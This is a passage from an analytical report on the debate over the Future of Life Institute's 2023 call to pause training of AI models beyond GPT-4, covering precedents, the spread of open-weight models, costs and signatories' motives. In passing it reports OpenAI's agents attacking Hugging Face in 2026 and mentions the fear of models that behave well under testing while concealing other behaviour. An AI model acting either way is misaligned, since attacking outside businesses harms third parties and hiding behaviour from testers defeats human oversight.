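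The inevitability argument is the broadest of the three, and some people who sympathised with the letter also accepted it. In June, Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* that Musk himself had not expected anyone to stop.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the FLI Open Letter Won't Work* agreed with FLI's intention but argued that the letter would fail because people learn from disasters, not from predictions of them. Physicists knew the atomic bomb was dangerous and built it anyway. Three months after Hiroshima, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the scientific work, called the pursuit of the bomb inevitable. By the same argument, AI companies would keep going until something went badly wrong.

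The author's claim that most physicists opposed the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, is doubtful. Many joined willingly because they feared a German weapon. The best-known protest, Leo Szilard's petition of July 1945, had about 70 signatures and concerned the use of the bomb on Japan. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and most countries with the money and skill to make them have chosen not to.

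The argument has been more accurate as a prediction about companies. OpenAI suspended training in 2026 after its agents attacked another business. Anthropic's delay that November is the main exception, since Amodei said no incident had caused it.

Even if a model beyond GPT-4 was certain to be built, it need not have been built in 2023. FLI was asking for a delay, and whether that could work depended on how many companies were able to break it. The FAQ describes them as "a very small pool of actors", and the release dates support this. After GPT-4 in March, the next models on Epoch AI's list of those trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP came out in November 2023, eight months after the letter. They were OpenAI's own GPT-4 Turbo and a model from a start-up called Inflection. Google announced the largest version of Gemini in December. Other companies may have trained large models without releasing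 them, but a pause would have needed the consent of only perhaps half a dozen firms.

### The biologists who stopped

FLI also replied that scientists had halted dangerous work before, and its main example was the Asilomar conference. The FAQ dates the halt to "the 60's and 70's", which is slightly too early, because biologists first made recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms) in 1972.

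Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford did this first. Berg had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria infected people, and he postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a fairly simple way to splice genes into bacteria and grow copies of them, so many other laboratories could soon try similar work.

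In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider drawing up guidelines, and proposed an international meeting. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the moratorium.

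About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The participants thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do yet. The NIH issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared harm did not appear.

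The moratorium lasted about seven months, close to the six FLI wanted, and ended with safety rules that researchers had helped to write. Scientists had stopped before any accident, because of a danger nobody had demonstrated, which is a good answer to the claim that people never stop in advance. Gene splicing later resumed and became an industry, so the moratorium doesn't show that people can stop a technology for good, but FLI was not asking for that.

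An AI pause would even have been easier in some ways. Many laboratories could splice genes, and an experiment fit in a flask on a bench, whereas a frontier training run in 2023 needed thousands of chips and a large building. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, broke the later rules by using a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified. The public learned of it months later from the journal *Science*.

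But the biologists of 1974 had less to lose than OpenAI or Google. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company in the field, in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. The NIH guidelines bound companies only if they took NIH money, though many chose to comply anyway. Berg, Cohen and Boyer were also offering to stop their own experiments, and their letter made clear which ones other biologists should put off. Most of FLI's signatories were asking other people to stop, at a limit FLI had not defined.

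The Future of Life Institute lists four more precedents in a footnote to its letter, without saying what happened in any of them:

- **Human cloning.** Many countries banned the cloning of babies after Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned person since, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades later.
- **Human germline modification**, meaning genetic changes that children inherit. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to go ahead before the safety questions were settled. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.
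- **Gain-of-function research**, which can make a germ more dangerous in order to study it. The American government stopped funding some of this work from 2014 to 2017. That did not bind laboratories abroad.
- **Eugenics.** Governments sterilised hundreds of thousands of people, about 400,000 of them in Nazi Germany alone, so this is hardly a case of stopping in time.

Cloning is the most encouraging of these examples, but it is also the easiest to give up, because cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, few parents want a cloned child, and no army needs one. Germline editing is a better guide to what a ban on AI training might achieve. One determined man broke the rule, his government punished him, and the practice did not become common. That would be a good result if the danger were limited to a few patients, but a poor one if a single violation could cause a catastrophe, as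 some of FLI's signatories feared.

### How far GPT-4's level has spread

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's scale. They came from 12 developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the models, and 14 of those are above its figure for GPT-4. Those 14 came from seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, ByteDance and Zhipu. These counts are rough, since many developers keep their compute secret and Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

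Models as capable as GPT-4 have also become very cheap to use. In March 2023 OpenAI charged a blended $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4, which scored 86% on a broad multiple-choice test. By February 2025, according to price data from Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88% for $0.18, about one two-hundredth of the price. Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study in which the cost of solving a problem fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test but 3.2 on another. Prices like these explain how a capability reaches ordinary businesses, but they don't measure how many companies can train the next model.

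Training a model to GPT-4's level now takes less compute too. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's general index of capability, compared with 126 for the first GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a quarter of GPT-4's compute, so a pause set at GPT-4's compute would not have covered it. It is now plainly too late to stop AI from reaching GPT-4's level of ability.

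At the frontier, though, the lead has mostly passed between the same few companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the same index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. The lead then changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the first five reasoning models that Epoch AI lists as setting a new record from September 2024 onwards. In tests of hacking ability, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has consistently found that the most capable models are closed ones, whose developers do not publish the weights.

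Researchers have measured in several ways how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and finds that an open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, took more than a year to match GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects more recent figures. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber abilities.

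| Measurement | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 catching up with GPT-4 on WeirdML | More than 12 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber abilities, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The shortest estimates probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. By that measure, a four-month gap would be nearly eight months. It also notes that the private tests may overstate the gap, because some private testers run Chinese models through outside hosts that may degrade their performance.

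A given level of ability spreads within months, while a few companies keep producing the next one. This weakens the "too late" argument, because if those companies delay a model, open-weight models of similar ability will probably come later too. The argument gets stronger as the lag between closed and open models shrinks. In 2023, developers of open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4, so they were unlikely to pass it during a six-month pause. With a lag of four months, they could catch up before the end of a pause that covered only the closed laboratories, as Chinese laboratories might.

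A lag of a few months between closed and open models can still be useful, because each extra month gives people more time to repair software before anyone can download the means to attack it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and partner organisations had already been using it to repair their programs before the public had access. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the record before Mythos. By October an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could turn Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

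## Would six months have turned into a lasting stop?

A few months' delay can give people time to prepare, but Bloomberg's editors doubted that this pause would end. They wrote in a Bloomberg Opinion editorial that the problem "is not with the 'pause' per se". They thought even a worldwide six-month stop would barely slow AI, and it might do some good by drawing attention to safety. They were worried about the rule behind the pause.

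FLI's letter said that laboratories should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. The editors called this "a formula for outright stagnation". They reasoned that nobody can be fully confident that a technology will do only good, so developers who had to wait for that confidence would never start. They saw FLI's requests for new regulators, audits and institutions to handle economic disruption as part of the same outlook, and expected the pause to grow into "a more generalized opposition to progress".

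The editors wanted companies to keep building while safety work went on. They chose the AI Risk Management Framework as a model for governments. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology had published this voluntary guide in January 2023. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that it had also supported the framework. The two sides disagreed over whether voluntary guidance was enough for models more powerful than GPT-4.

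The editors also thought existing law could deal with most harm. Thierer quoted a fuller list in Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023): civil-rights law, consumer protection, agencies' power to recall defective products, and rules for particular industries. These can deal with a biased hiring program but are much weaker against a disaster, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Investors valued OpenAI at roughly $29 billion in early 2023, so the threat of a lawsuit gave it no more reason to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster than a $29 billion one.

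### Did FLI demand certainty?

The editors made FLI's sentence stricter when they paraphrased it. They changed "confident" to "fully confident", and they changed positive effects, which most readers would take to mean good on balance, to only positive effects. They also left out FLI's next sentence, which said that the confidence should increase with the size of the possible effects, so that a better spam filter, for example, would require very little confidence.

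The columnists could have made a stronger case from a phrase they did not quote. FLI wanted systems that followed its safety protocols to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Juries can convict on that standard without being certain, and American judges who put a number on it have tended to say about 90%. It is a poor fit for AI because the confidence needed depends on the harm. Nobody needs to be 90% sure that a model won't help a student cheat, but being only 90% sure that it won't kill everyone leaves a 10% chance that it will. FLI gave no number and did not say which harms it had in mind.

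The editors read the letter carelessly, but some of its supporters had the same worry. Mowshowitz, who wanted the pause, wrote on his blog, thezvi, that his biggest concern was the burden of proof, which seemed "not so far from a de facto ban". He thought no new technology with wide social effects could meet it. He would have asked developers to be certain that a new system could be contained and posed no existential risk, and to publish a risk assessment before releasing it. Developers would need more confidence than FLI required, but about far fewer things. They would not have to show, for example, that nobody would lose a job because of a model.

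### The precautionary principle

In *No to the AI Pause* (Faster, Please!, 2023), James Pethokoukis, an economics writer at AEI, feared that the pause contained the precautionary principle, which would "one day push for a permanent pause" well before anyone built AGI. Under this principle, whoever introduces a possibly dangerous technology must first show that it is safe enough. Normally a company may sell a new product until somebody shows that it does harm. Under the precautionary principle, the product stays off the market if nobody can show that it is safe or that it is harmful.

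Governments have adopted milder versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. This lets a government act before the evidence is complete, but it takes cost into account and does not require a ban. A group of scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. FLI's sentence is closer to the Wingspread version.

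Pethokoukis asked how the pandemic would have gone if somebody had paused research on mRNA vaccines in the late 2010s. That is a good question, but the vaccines also show that a technology can survive a strict burden of proof. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. The requirement delayed the vaccine by months, during which many people died, but did not stop it. Moderna knew from the start what kind of trial it had to run and what result would count, whereas no AI laboratory could have known what would satisfy FLI's requirement.

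Ronald Bailey argued in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023), the second of Reason's two articles against the letter, that nobody could meet this standard. He wrote that FLI was demanding "nearly perfect foresight", which people demonstrably lack. One of his examples was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at about three to one against the human race surviving the century. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because events with a 25% chance happen often, and because nobody would have been left to record Russell's forecast as a success if humanity had died out.

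The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (June 2026) used the same reasoning in reply to Anthropic's renewed interest in slowing down. It pointed out that after three years people were "still around" and American unemployment was only 4.3%. But FLI had not predicted extinction or mass unemployment by 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the month after the piece appeared.

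Bailey preferred trial and error, and quoted Altman's hope that releasing weaker models first would minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". He also quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who asked why anyone should design controls before knowing how future systems would fail. Trial and error works when people notice the error, survive it and can correct it before the next trial. Most software meets those conditions, but Altman's remark implies that some AI might not, and FLI was disputing how quickly companies should go on to the next trial. Hanson's point also supports spending longer with GPT-4, since people would learn more about how it fails before designing rules for its successor.

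### Cowen's question

Tyler Cowen raised the columnists' best objection in his column of 3 April 2023, when he asked "exactly what kind of proof would be necessary" for work to start again. He expected even a voluntary pause to attract regulators and perhaps congressional investigations. Once politicians took sides, he argued, they could keep extending the pause, and talented people might leave the companies that had stopped.

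Cowen also proposed a thought experiment, which Ferguson quoted in the column that BusinessWorld reprinted. He asked how much further along everybody would have been if, in 2006, they had agreed to suspend the development of social media for six months while they considered its possible harms. They would have been hardly any further along, because Facebook opened to the general public only that September and almost nobody had used social media yet.

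The comparison is not quite fair to FLI, which wanted people to keep using GPT-4 during the pause. It also poses a problem for anyone who relies on trial and error. Cowen noted that people still disputed the effects of social media in 2023. If 17 years of use by billions of people had not settled that dispute, learning by doing was slow too, and by then the companies were far too big for anyone to start again.

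Cowen also worried about small companies. In the extract on Marginal Revolution, he asked about a firm with an experiment under way but nowhere near a product. He argued that a suspension would hurt its prospects and entrench the incumbents, and that the firm might have been working on better safety methods or a cure for cancer. FLI's limit would have spared nearly all such firms, since they could not afford to train anything larger than GPT-4. His worry is more reasonable when applied to the audits and certification that were supposed to follow the pause, because these cost a start-up a larger share of its revenue than a large company.

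His prediction about politics has partly come true, although no pause took place. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. According to The Washington Times, its stated aim was to slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up". More than 230 groups, including Greenpeace, had called for a halt to building data centres, which they described as an environmental and social threat. Leicht objected in *Press Play To Continue* that a construction ban would crash the AI market. Later that year, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, Sanders told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that the Senate would act if they did not pause.

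This movement grew without a pause, so Cowen was wrong to expect a pause to be what brought politicians in. But its growth does support his fear that a pause would be extended. If Congress had imposed one because of the danger from advanced models, people who cared mainly about electricity bills or jobs would have had their own reasons to keep it, and no safety test would have satisfied them.

### What FLI said about ending it

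The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made Cowen's question harder to answer by conceding in its FAQ that the coordination it wanted "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The laboratories would then reach the end of the pause with the work unfinished. They could resume training without the protocols, and the pause would have achieved much less than FLI hoped, or they could wait for the protocols and extend the pause beyond six months. FLI did not say which it preferred, only that the pause could "help channel the political will" for the remaining work.

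The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, much like Cowen, asked how anyone would know that it was safe to resume, and why the precautionary principle wouldn't apply forever. Mowshowitz thought this a very good question, and answered that training could resume once "highly robust checks" showed that models were nowhere near the level at which they might threaten human survival. He had named a kind of evidence that would justify resuming, but somebody would still have to choose the checks and the level.

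He was less impressed by Cowen's claim that temporary government programmes tend to become permanent, because he saw no government programme in the letter. This again overlooks the moratorium that FLI wanted as a fallback. He argued more convincingly that if safety measures take a long time to prepare, that is a reason to begin early.

FLI's favourite precedent, the 1974 call for a pause in gene-splicing research, offered a better model. The biologists behind it asked colleagues to wait until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them, and proposed a review meeting for early the next year. FLI called for a halt without proposing a similar meeting. It could have named a date and a group of people who would decide then whether training should restart, and under what rules.

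Another option was to pause only until governments had set up a regulator, as advocates suggested in the debate that Astral Codex Ten described. It is easier to verify that an agency exists than that a model is safe, which people can argue about indefinitely. But the agency might then refuse every application. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, founded in 1975, which it says prevented accidents by preventing power stations. That is an exaggeration, since reactors planned earlier kept opening for two decades, one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and high costs and weak demand ended many projects. Still, American companies built very few new reactors under the commission, even though no law ever banned them.

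FLI eventually stated a condition for ending a stop, but as part of a much bigger request. In October 2025 it organised a second public statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The editors had predicted something like this. Within three years of asking for six months, FLI was asking for a stop with no end date, though only on superintelligence and not on every model beyond GPT-4. *Deconfusing Pauses* distinguishes a long-term moratorium, in which the great powers ban the technology outright, from measures that merely slow it down. FLI's 2023 letter combined the length of a slowdown with the burden of proof of a moratorium, so readers could reasonably take it for either.

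### Why a pause might be hard to lift

The columnists mostly expected politicians and timid regulators to extend the pause. Later in 2023, people who take the danger seriously gave another reason to expect this, a technical one. Nobody knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe. Many researchers most fear a model that behaves well under testing and hides what it would do otherwise, and passing more tests does little to rule that out. If governments required proof of safety, laboratories would not have it after six months and might not have it after decades.

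A long pause could also become more frightening to end. Chips and AI methods would keep improving, so the first training run after the pause would be a much bigger step than usual. Each year, a cautious government would have more reason to refuse permission for it. The effect is small over six months, and Mowshowitz dismissed it for a pause of that length.

Past stops give a mixed picture.

| Stop | Planned end | What happened |
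|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments, 1974 | A review meeting early the next year | Ended after about seven months, with rules |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors, 2011 | Three months | None reopened |
| American funding for some gain-of-function research, 2014 | Adoption of a new review policy | Ended after about three years |
| Amazon's sale of facial recognition to American police, 2020 | One year, to give Congress time to pass rules | Extended indefinitely in 2021 |
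| American student-loan payments, 2020 | 60 days | Extended repeatedly until Congress fixed an end in 2023 |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | When OpenAI met the regulator's demands | Ended after about four weeks |

Six well-known cases cannot show how often a temporary stop becomes a lasting one, but the differences between them are informative. Italy's data-protection authority gave OpenAI a list of demands, including a privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and a check on users' ages. OpenAI made enough changes to bring ChatGPT back before the end of April and was to make the rest later. Both biological stops ended once the promised review or policy was in place.

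The closest match to Cowen's fear is another AI moratorium, Amazon's. The company said it would stop selling facial recognition to police for a year so that Congress could write rules. Congress passed none, and Amazon kept the moratorium after the year ended, though police forces went on using facial recognition from other suppliers. Like Amazon, FLI was counting on governments to act within months.

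Germany's nuclear phase-out is the best warning that politics could turn a pause into a lasting stop. Angela Merkel's government closed the seven oldest reactors after the Fukushima accident, parliament soon voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last three plants shut on 15 April 2023. But Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had already planned a phase-out once before, while AI faced no comparable opposition in 2023. Since then, the pressure has mostly favoured the companies. Trump revoked the requirement to report large training runs, and Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause.

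The training pauses of 2026 were all short, and the companies judged for themselves when to resume. They show that a laboratory can stop and later resume, which is unsurprising when stopping earns it nothing. They don't test what Cowen feared, a pause that politicians could extend. The industry also hasn't agreed on what would end a pause. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki hoping for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established", which had not happened by September 2026.

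### What six months would cost

In their case for hurrying, the editors wrote that by 2030 AI "might be contributing more than $15 trillion to the global economy". They named no source, but the figure matches *Sizing the prize*, a study by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, which estimated that AI could contribute up to $15.7 trillion in 2030. According to Chainey (2017), in *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030*, PwC launched the study at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, China, in June 2017. OpenAI's first GPT model came out a year later.

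The editors turned PwC's upper limit, "up to", into a minimum, "more than". PwC was partly to blame, because it had already dropped the qualification in a press release and said that AI "will" contribute the full amount (PwC, 2017). The estimate covers every kind of AI, including medical image analysis and traffic control, which a pause on models beyond GPT-4 would not have affected. PwC attributed $6.6 trillion to higher productivity and $9.1 trillion to people buying better and more varied products. It also advises companies on using AI, so it stood to gain from a large estimate.

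Even so, the number is useful for working out how much safety a pause would need to buy. Suppose it delays all of AI's benefits by six months. By the end of 2030 the world has then missed half a year's worth at the 2030 rate, or about $7.5 trillion. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, nearly ten years of the world's output. The pause breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by

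$7.5 trillion ÷ $1,000 trillion = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points.

The $1,000 trillion is an assumption, chosen to be round. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Cost of the pause | Break-even fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.5 trillion | 0.75 points |
| The pause delays only a tenth of AI's benefits | $0.75 trillion | 0.075 points |
| AI adds $3 trillion a year, not $15 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 0.15 points |
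| The catastrophe costs $100 trillion | $7.5 trillion | 7.5 points |
| The catastrophe costs $8,000 trillion | $7.5 trillion | 0.09 points |
| The pause lasts ten years | $150 trillion | 15 points |
| The pause has a 10% chance of lasting ten years | $21.75 trillion | 2.2 points |

The $8,000 trillion row is eight billion lives at $1 million each, far less than American agencies use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The original $1,000 trillion is therefore low for extinction. But however large the catastrophe, a pause is justified only if it reduces the danger, and six months in 2023 might have reduced it by almost nothing. If Mowshowitz was right that the laboratories would lose little progress, both the cost and the benefit would have been small.

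In the last row, which reflects the editors' argument, a 10% chance of a ten-year stop raises the expected delay to 1.45 years. That is nearly three times as long as planned, so the pause must improve safety almost three times as much to be justified. The row assumes that the extra years bring no extra safety, which is slightly unfair to FLI. An extension might be justified if governments made it because researchers were making progress on a real danger, but the editors would be right if the pause continued because nobody had agreed on how to end it. FLI made its proposal harder to justify by leaving out a condition for resuming.

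Money also leaves out the people who would die waiting for better medicine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, counted them in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give them about 1,400. Launching it at once raises their life expectancy if

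(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the probability that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%.

That compares launching now with never launching, but a pause is a choice between launching now and launching later. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 31 million in six months, which is just under 0.4% of the world's population. If each of those people would otherwise have had the same long life as everybody else, a six-month wait is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.4 percentage points. That is close to the first figure in the table, although it comes from entirely different assumptions.

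In Bostrom's fuller model, the best wait is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is fast, a long wait is unnecessary, and if there is none, waiting usually gains nothing. For many of the model's settings, the best plan is to move quickly until AGI is within reach and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause FLI proposed, at GPT-4, would have come much earlier. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

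The mathematician Olle Häggström, by contrast, calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). Much depends on whose lives count. Bostrom's calculation includes only people already alive, so it treats extinction as the loss of eight billion lives and leaves out the generations that might have followed. He left the wider calculation for later work, but in a 2003 paper he had shown that if future generations count, a small reduction in the risk can justify even a very long delay.

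## Did the signatories have hidden motives?

Some critics objected that FLI was worrying about people in the distant future while neglecting those whom AI was already harming. Others accused Elon Musk of trying to slow down a competitor, FLI of trying to get public money, or the signatories in general of advertising the technology they said they feared. James Pethokoukis, by contrast, took the signatories' case at face value and objected to the rule they wanted.

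### Musk and OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in 2015 and reportedly promised it up to $1 billion. He left its board in 2018 after failing to take control. He had no part in OpenAI by March 2023, when it had the best-known AI product in the world.

Musk was already preparing to compete in AI when he signed the letter. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*, he registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the letter's date, and was its sole director. The public learned of this only in mid-April, when the filing surfaced (eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*). Silicon Republic relayed a report that he had also bought 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train large models.

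By 18 April, Musk had told Fox News that he would build his own chatbot to counter what he considered ChatGPT's liberal bias (Associated Press, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’*, 2023). He formally launched the venture as xAI on 12 July, and Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon,’*, contrasted the launch with his years of warnings about AI. Musk had a conflict of interest when he signed the letter, and its readers had no way of knowing about it.

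A pause would have helped him, though probably not by much. If the 10,000 chips were A100s running at 35% of their rated speed, they would produce about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. A run the size of GPT-4's would then take

(2.1 × 10²⁵) ÷ (1.1 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 220 days.

X.AI could have trained at full speed for all six months without reaching the letter's limit, while OpenAI could not have trained anything more powerful than GPT-4. But OpenAI said it was not training GPT-5 anyway.

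Musk had also worried about AI for years before he had an AI company to protect. *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015) covered an earlier FLI letter, which Musk signed in July 2015, some months before OpenAI existed. That letter was about a different danger, weapons that choose their own targets, but it makes it harder to argue that his fears began in 2023.

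In June 2023 Musk told a technology conference in France, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause." He said he had only wanted to put his opinion on record, Mollman reported. If this is true, he can't have been counting on the pause to catch up. But he said it after nobody had agreed, and it makes him look principled, so it is weak evidence. The record doesn't support even a best guess about his motives. Fear of AI and a wish to catch up are compatible, though, since someone who thinks AI is dangerous in other people's hands has a reason to build his own.

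Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), rejected the charge within days. He called it "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no role in drafting the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI also said in its FAQ that its staff had written the letter. These statements answer the claim that Musk was behind the letter, but they don't explain why he signed it.

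FLI's FAQ doesn't mention Musk's donations or X.AI, although FLI had promised to keep it up to date. Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. His foundation gave €3,531,696 in 2021, the largest gift from any donor FLI listed that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Reuters first called the foundation FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to a major donor. FLI had other rich supporters, including Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, so it may not have needed Musk's money by 2023.

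### Tesla and Twitter

A Slate columnist (2023) thought Musk's talk of existential risk was personal branding that drew attention away from Tesla. He considered Tesla's driver-assistance software the most immediate and lethal AI risk people faced. Mind Matters' *The Irony in Musk's AI Distrust* (2023) names the columnist as Edward Niedermeyer.

Niedermeyer's argument depends on drivers staying alert when software makes a mistake every few miles, but learning to stop watching when it goes hundreds of miles between mistakes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one system makes a dangerous error every 5 miles and its alert driver misses one error in 20,000. It crashes every 100,000 miles. If a better system makes a dangerous error only every 500 miles, but its bored driver misses one in 100, it crashes every 50,000 miles. Software with a hundredth of the errors can therefore cause twice as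 many crashes.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to strengthen the software's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The following April, federal safety regulators linked drivers' misuse of the software to at least 13 fatal crashes. Niedermeyer was right about the danger, but that has little bearing on whether laboratories should have trained a successor to GPT-4. If anything, his argument supports FLI, because people may also stop checking a chatbot's answers as it improves.

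The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar complaint five years earlier, saying that if Musk were serious about AI he would stop building self-driving cars (Morris, 2018). Musk answered that a car's software is narrow, while general AI would have vastly more computing power and open-ended goals. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't excuse carelessness about self-driving cars.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, told Reuters it was "pretty rich" for Musk to sign a letter that warned of propaganda. Misinformation had reportedly increased on Twitter since he bought it, and the company was about to charge researchers for the data they used to study the problem. Neither Musk nor Twitter responded to Reuters.

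### A pitch for public money

National Review's writer approved of the letter's sentence saying that unelected tech leaders should not make decisions about AI, but concluded that this deference to elected lawmakers served only to "grease the skids" for requests for money. The writer saw FLI's policy requests as a call for bigger government, more spending and protection for industry, presented in terms that Washington's spenders would find irresistible.

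The rest of the piece argues that the spending is unnecessary. The writer concedes that automation will take over routine jobs and cause political trouble, but says that past attempts to protect workers from new technology failed and living standards rose anyway. The writer also quotes two computer scientists who doubted that machines would soon rival the human brain, and complains that FLI showed none of their humility. The piece concludes that readers should be reaching for their wallets.

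FLI openly asked for public money in the letter, but not for itself. By 31 March it had counted more than 1,500 professors among the signatories, and a few of them could have benefited because they would have been eligible for safety grants. It had also counted more than 1,800 chief executives, who had much less to gain from new regulators. The main request, a pause, would have cost taxpayers almost nothing.

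The piece also misdescribes the letter's proposal by quoting it as a moratorium on "the training of AI systems" and cutting the words "more powerful than GPT-4", which makes a narrow request sound like a ban. The complaint about certainty is wrong too, since FLI wrote in its FAQ, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

The writer's passing warning about regulatory capture is stronger than the piece's main charge. The writer argued that new regulators are especially likely to come under the control of the industry they supervise. An agency without its own experts has to borrow them from the companies, and in 2023 most people who understood frontier models worked for a few laboratories. FLI did not respond to this warning or to the charge about money in its FAQ.

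### Selling AI by frightening people

The linguist Emily Bender was glad that the letter asked about propaganda, but she called its later questions "unhinged #AIhype, helping those building this stuff sell it". The Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant developed the idea in *Afraid of AI?* (31 March 2023). Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* summarises his case as being that OpenAI had no need to fear scaring off customers, because it was selling fearsome power.

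Olson made a milder version of the complaint at Bloomberg, writing that the letter over-hyped chatbots. She also mentioned "strange inconsistencies with the signatories" but set them aside without saying what they were. She may have meant Musk or the false names on the list.

Merchant's theory fits OpenAI better than it fits FLI. Sam Altman had written in February that his company would act as if the risks were existential, which also signaled to customers and investors how powerful its products might become. But FLI was asking OpenAI not to build its next product, so it is unlikely that FLI meant to advertise it. FLI also said it had supported the Federal Trade Commission's action against misleading claims about AI. Bender was more careful than some of the columnists who followed her, since she described an effect of the letter and not necessarily its purpose.

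Arvind Narayanan thought instead that exaggerating the danger would lead companies to lock down their models, making it harder for outsiders to find the real problems. Companies have become more secretive, but the letter probably had little to do with it, because OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's technical details two weeks before it was published.

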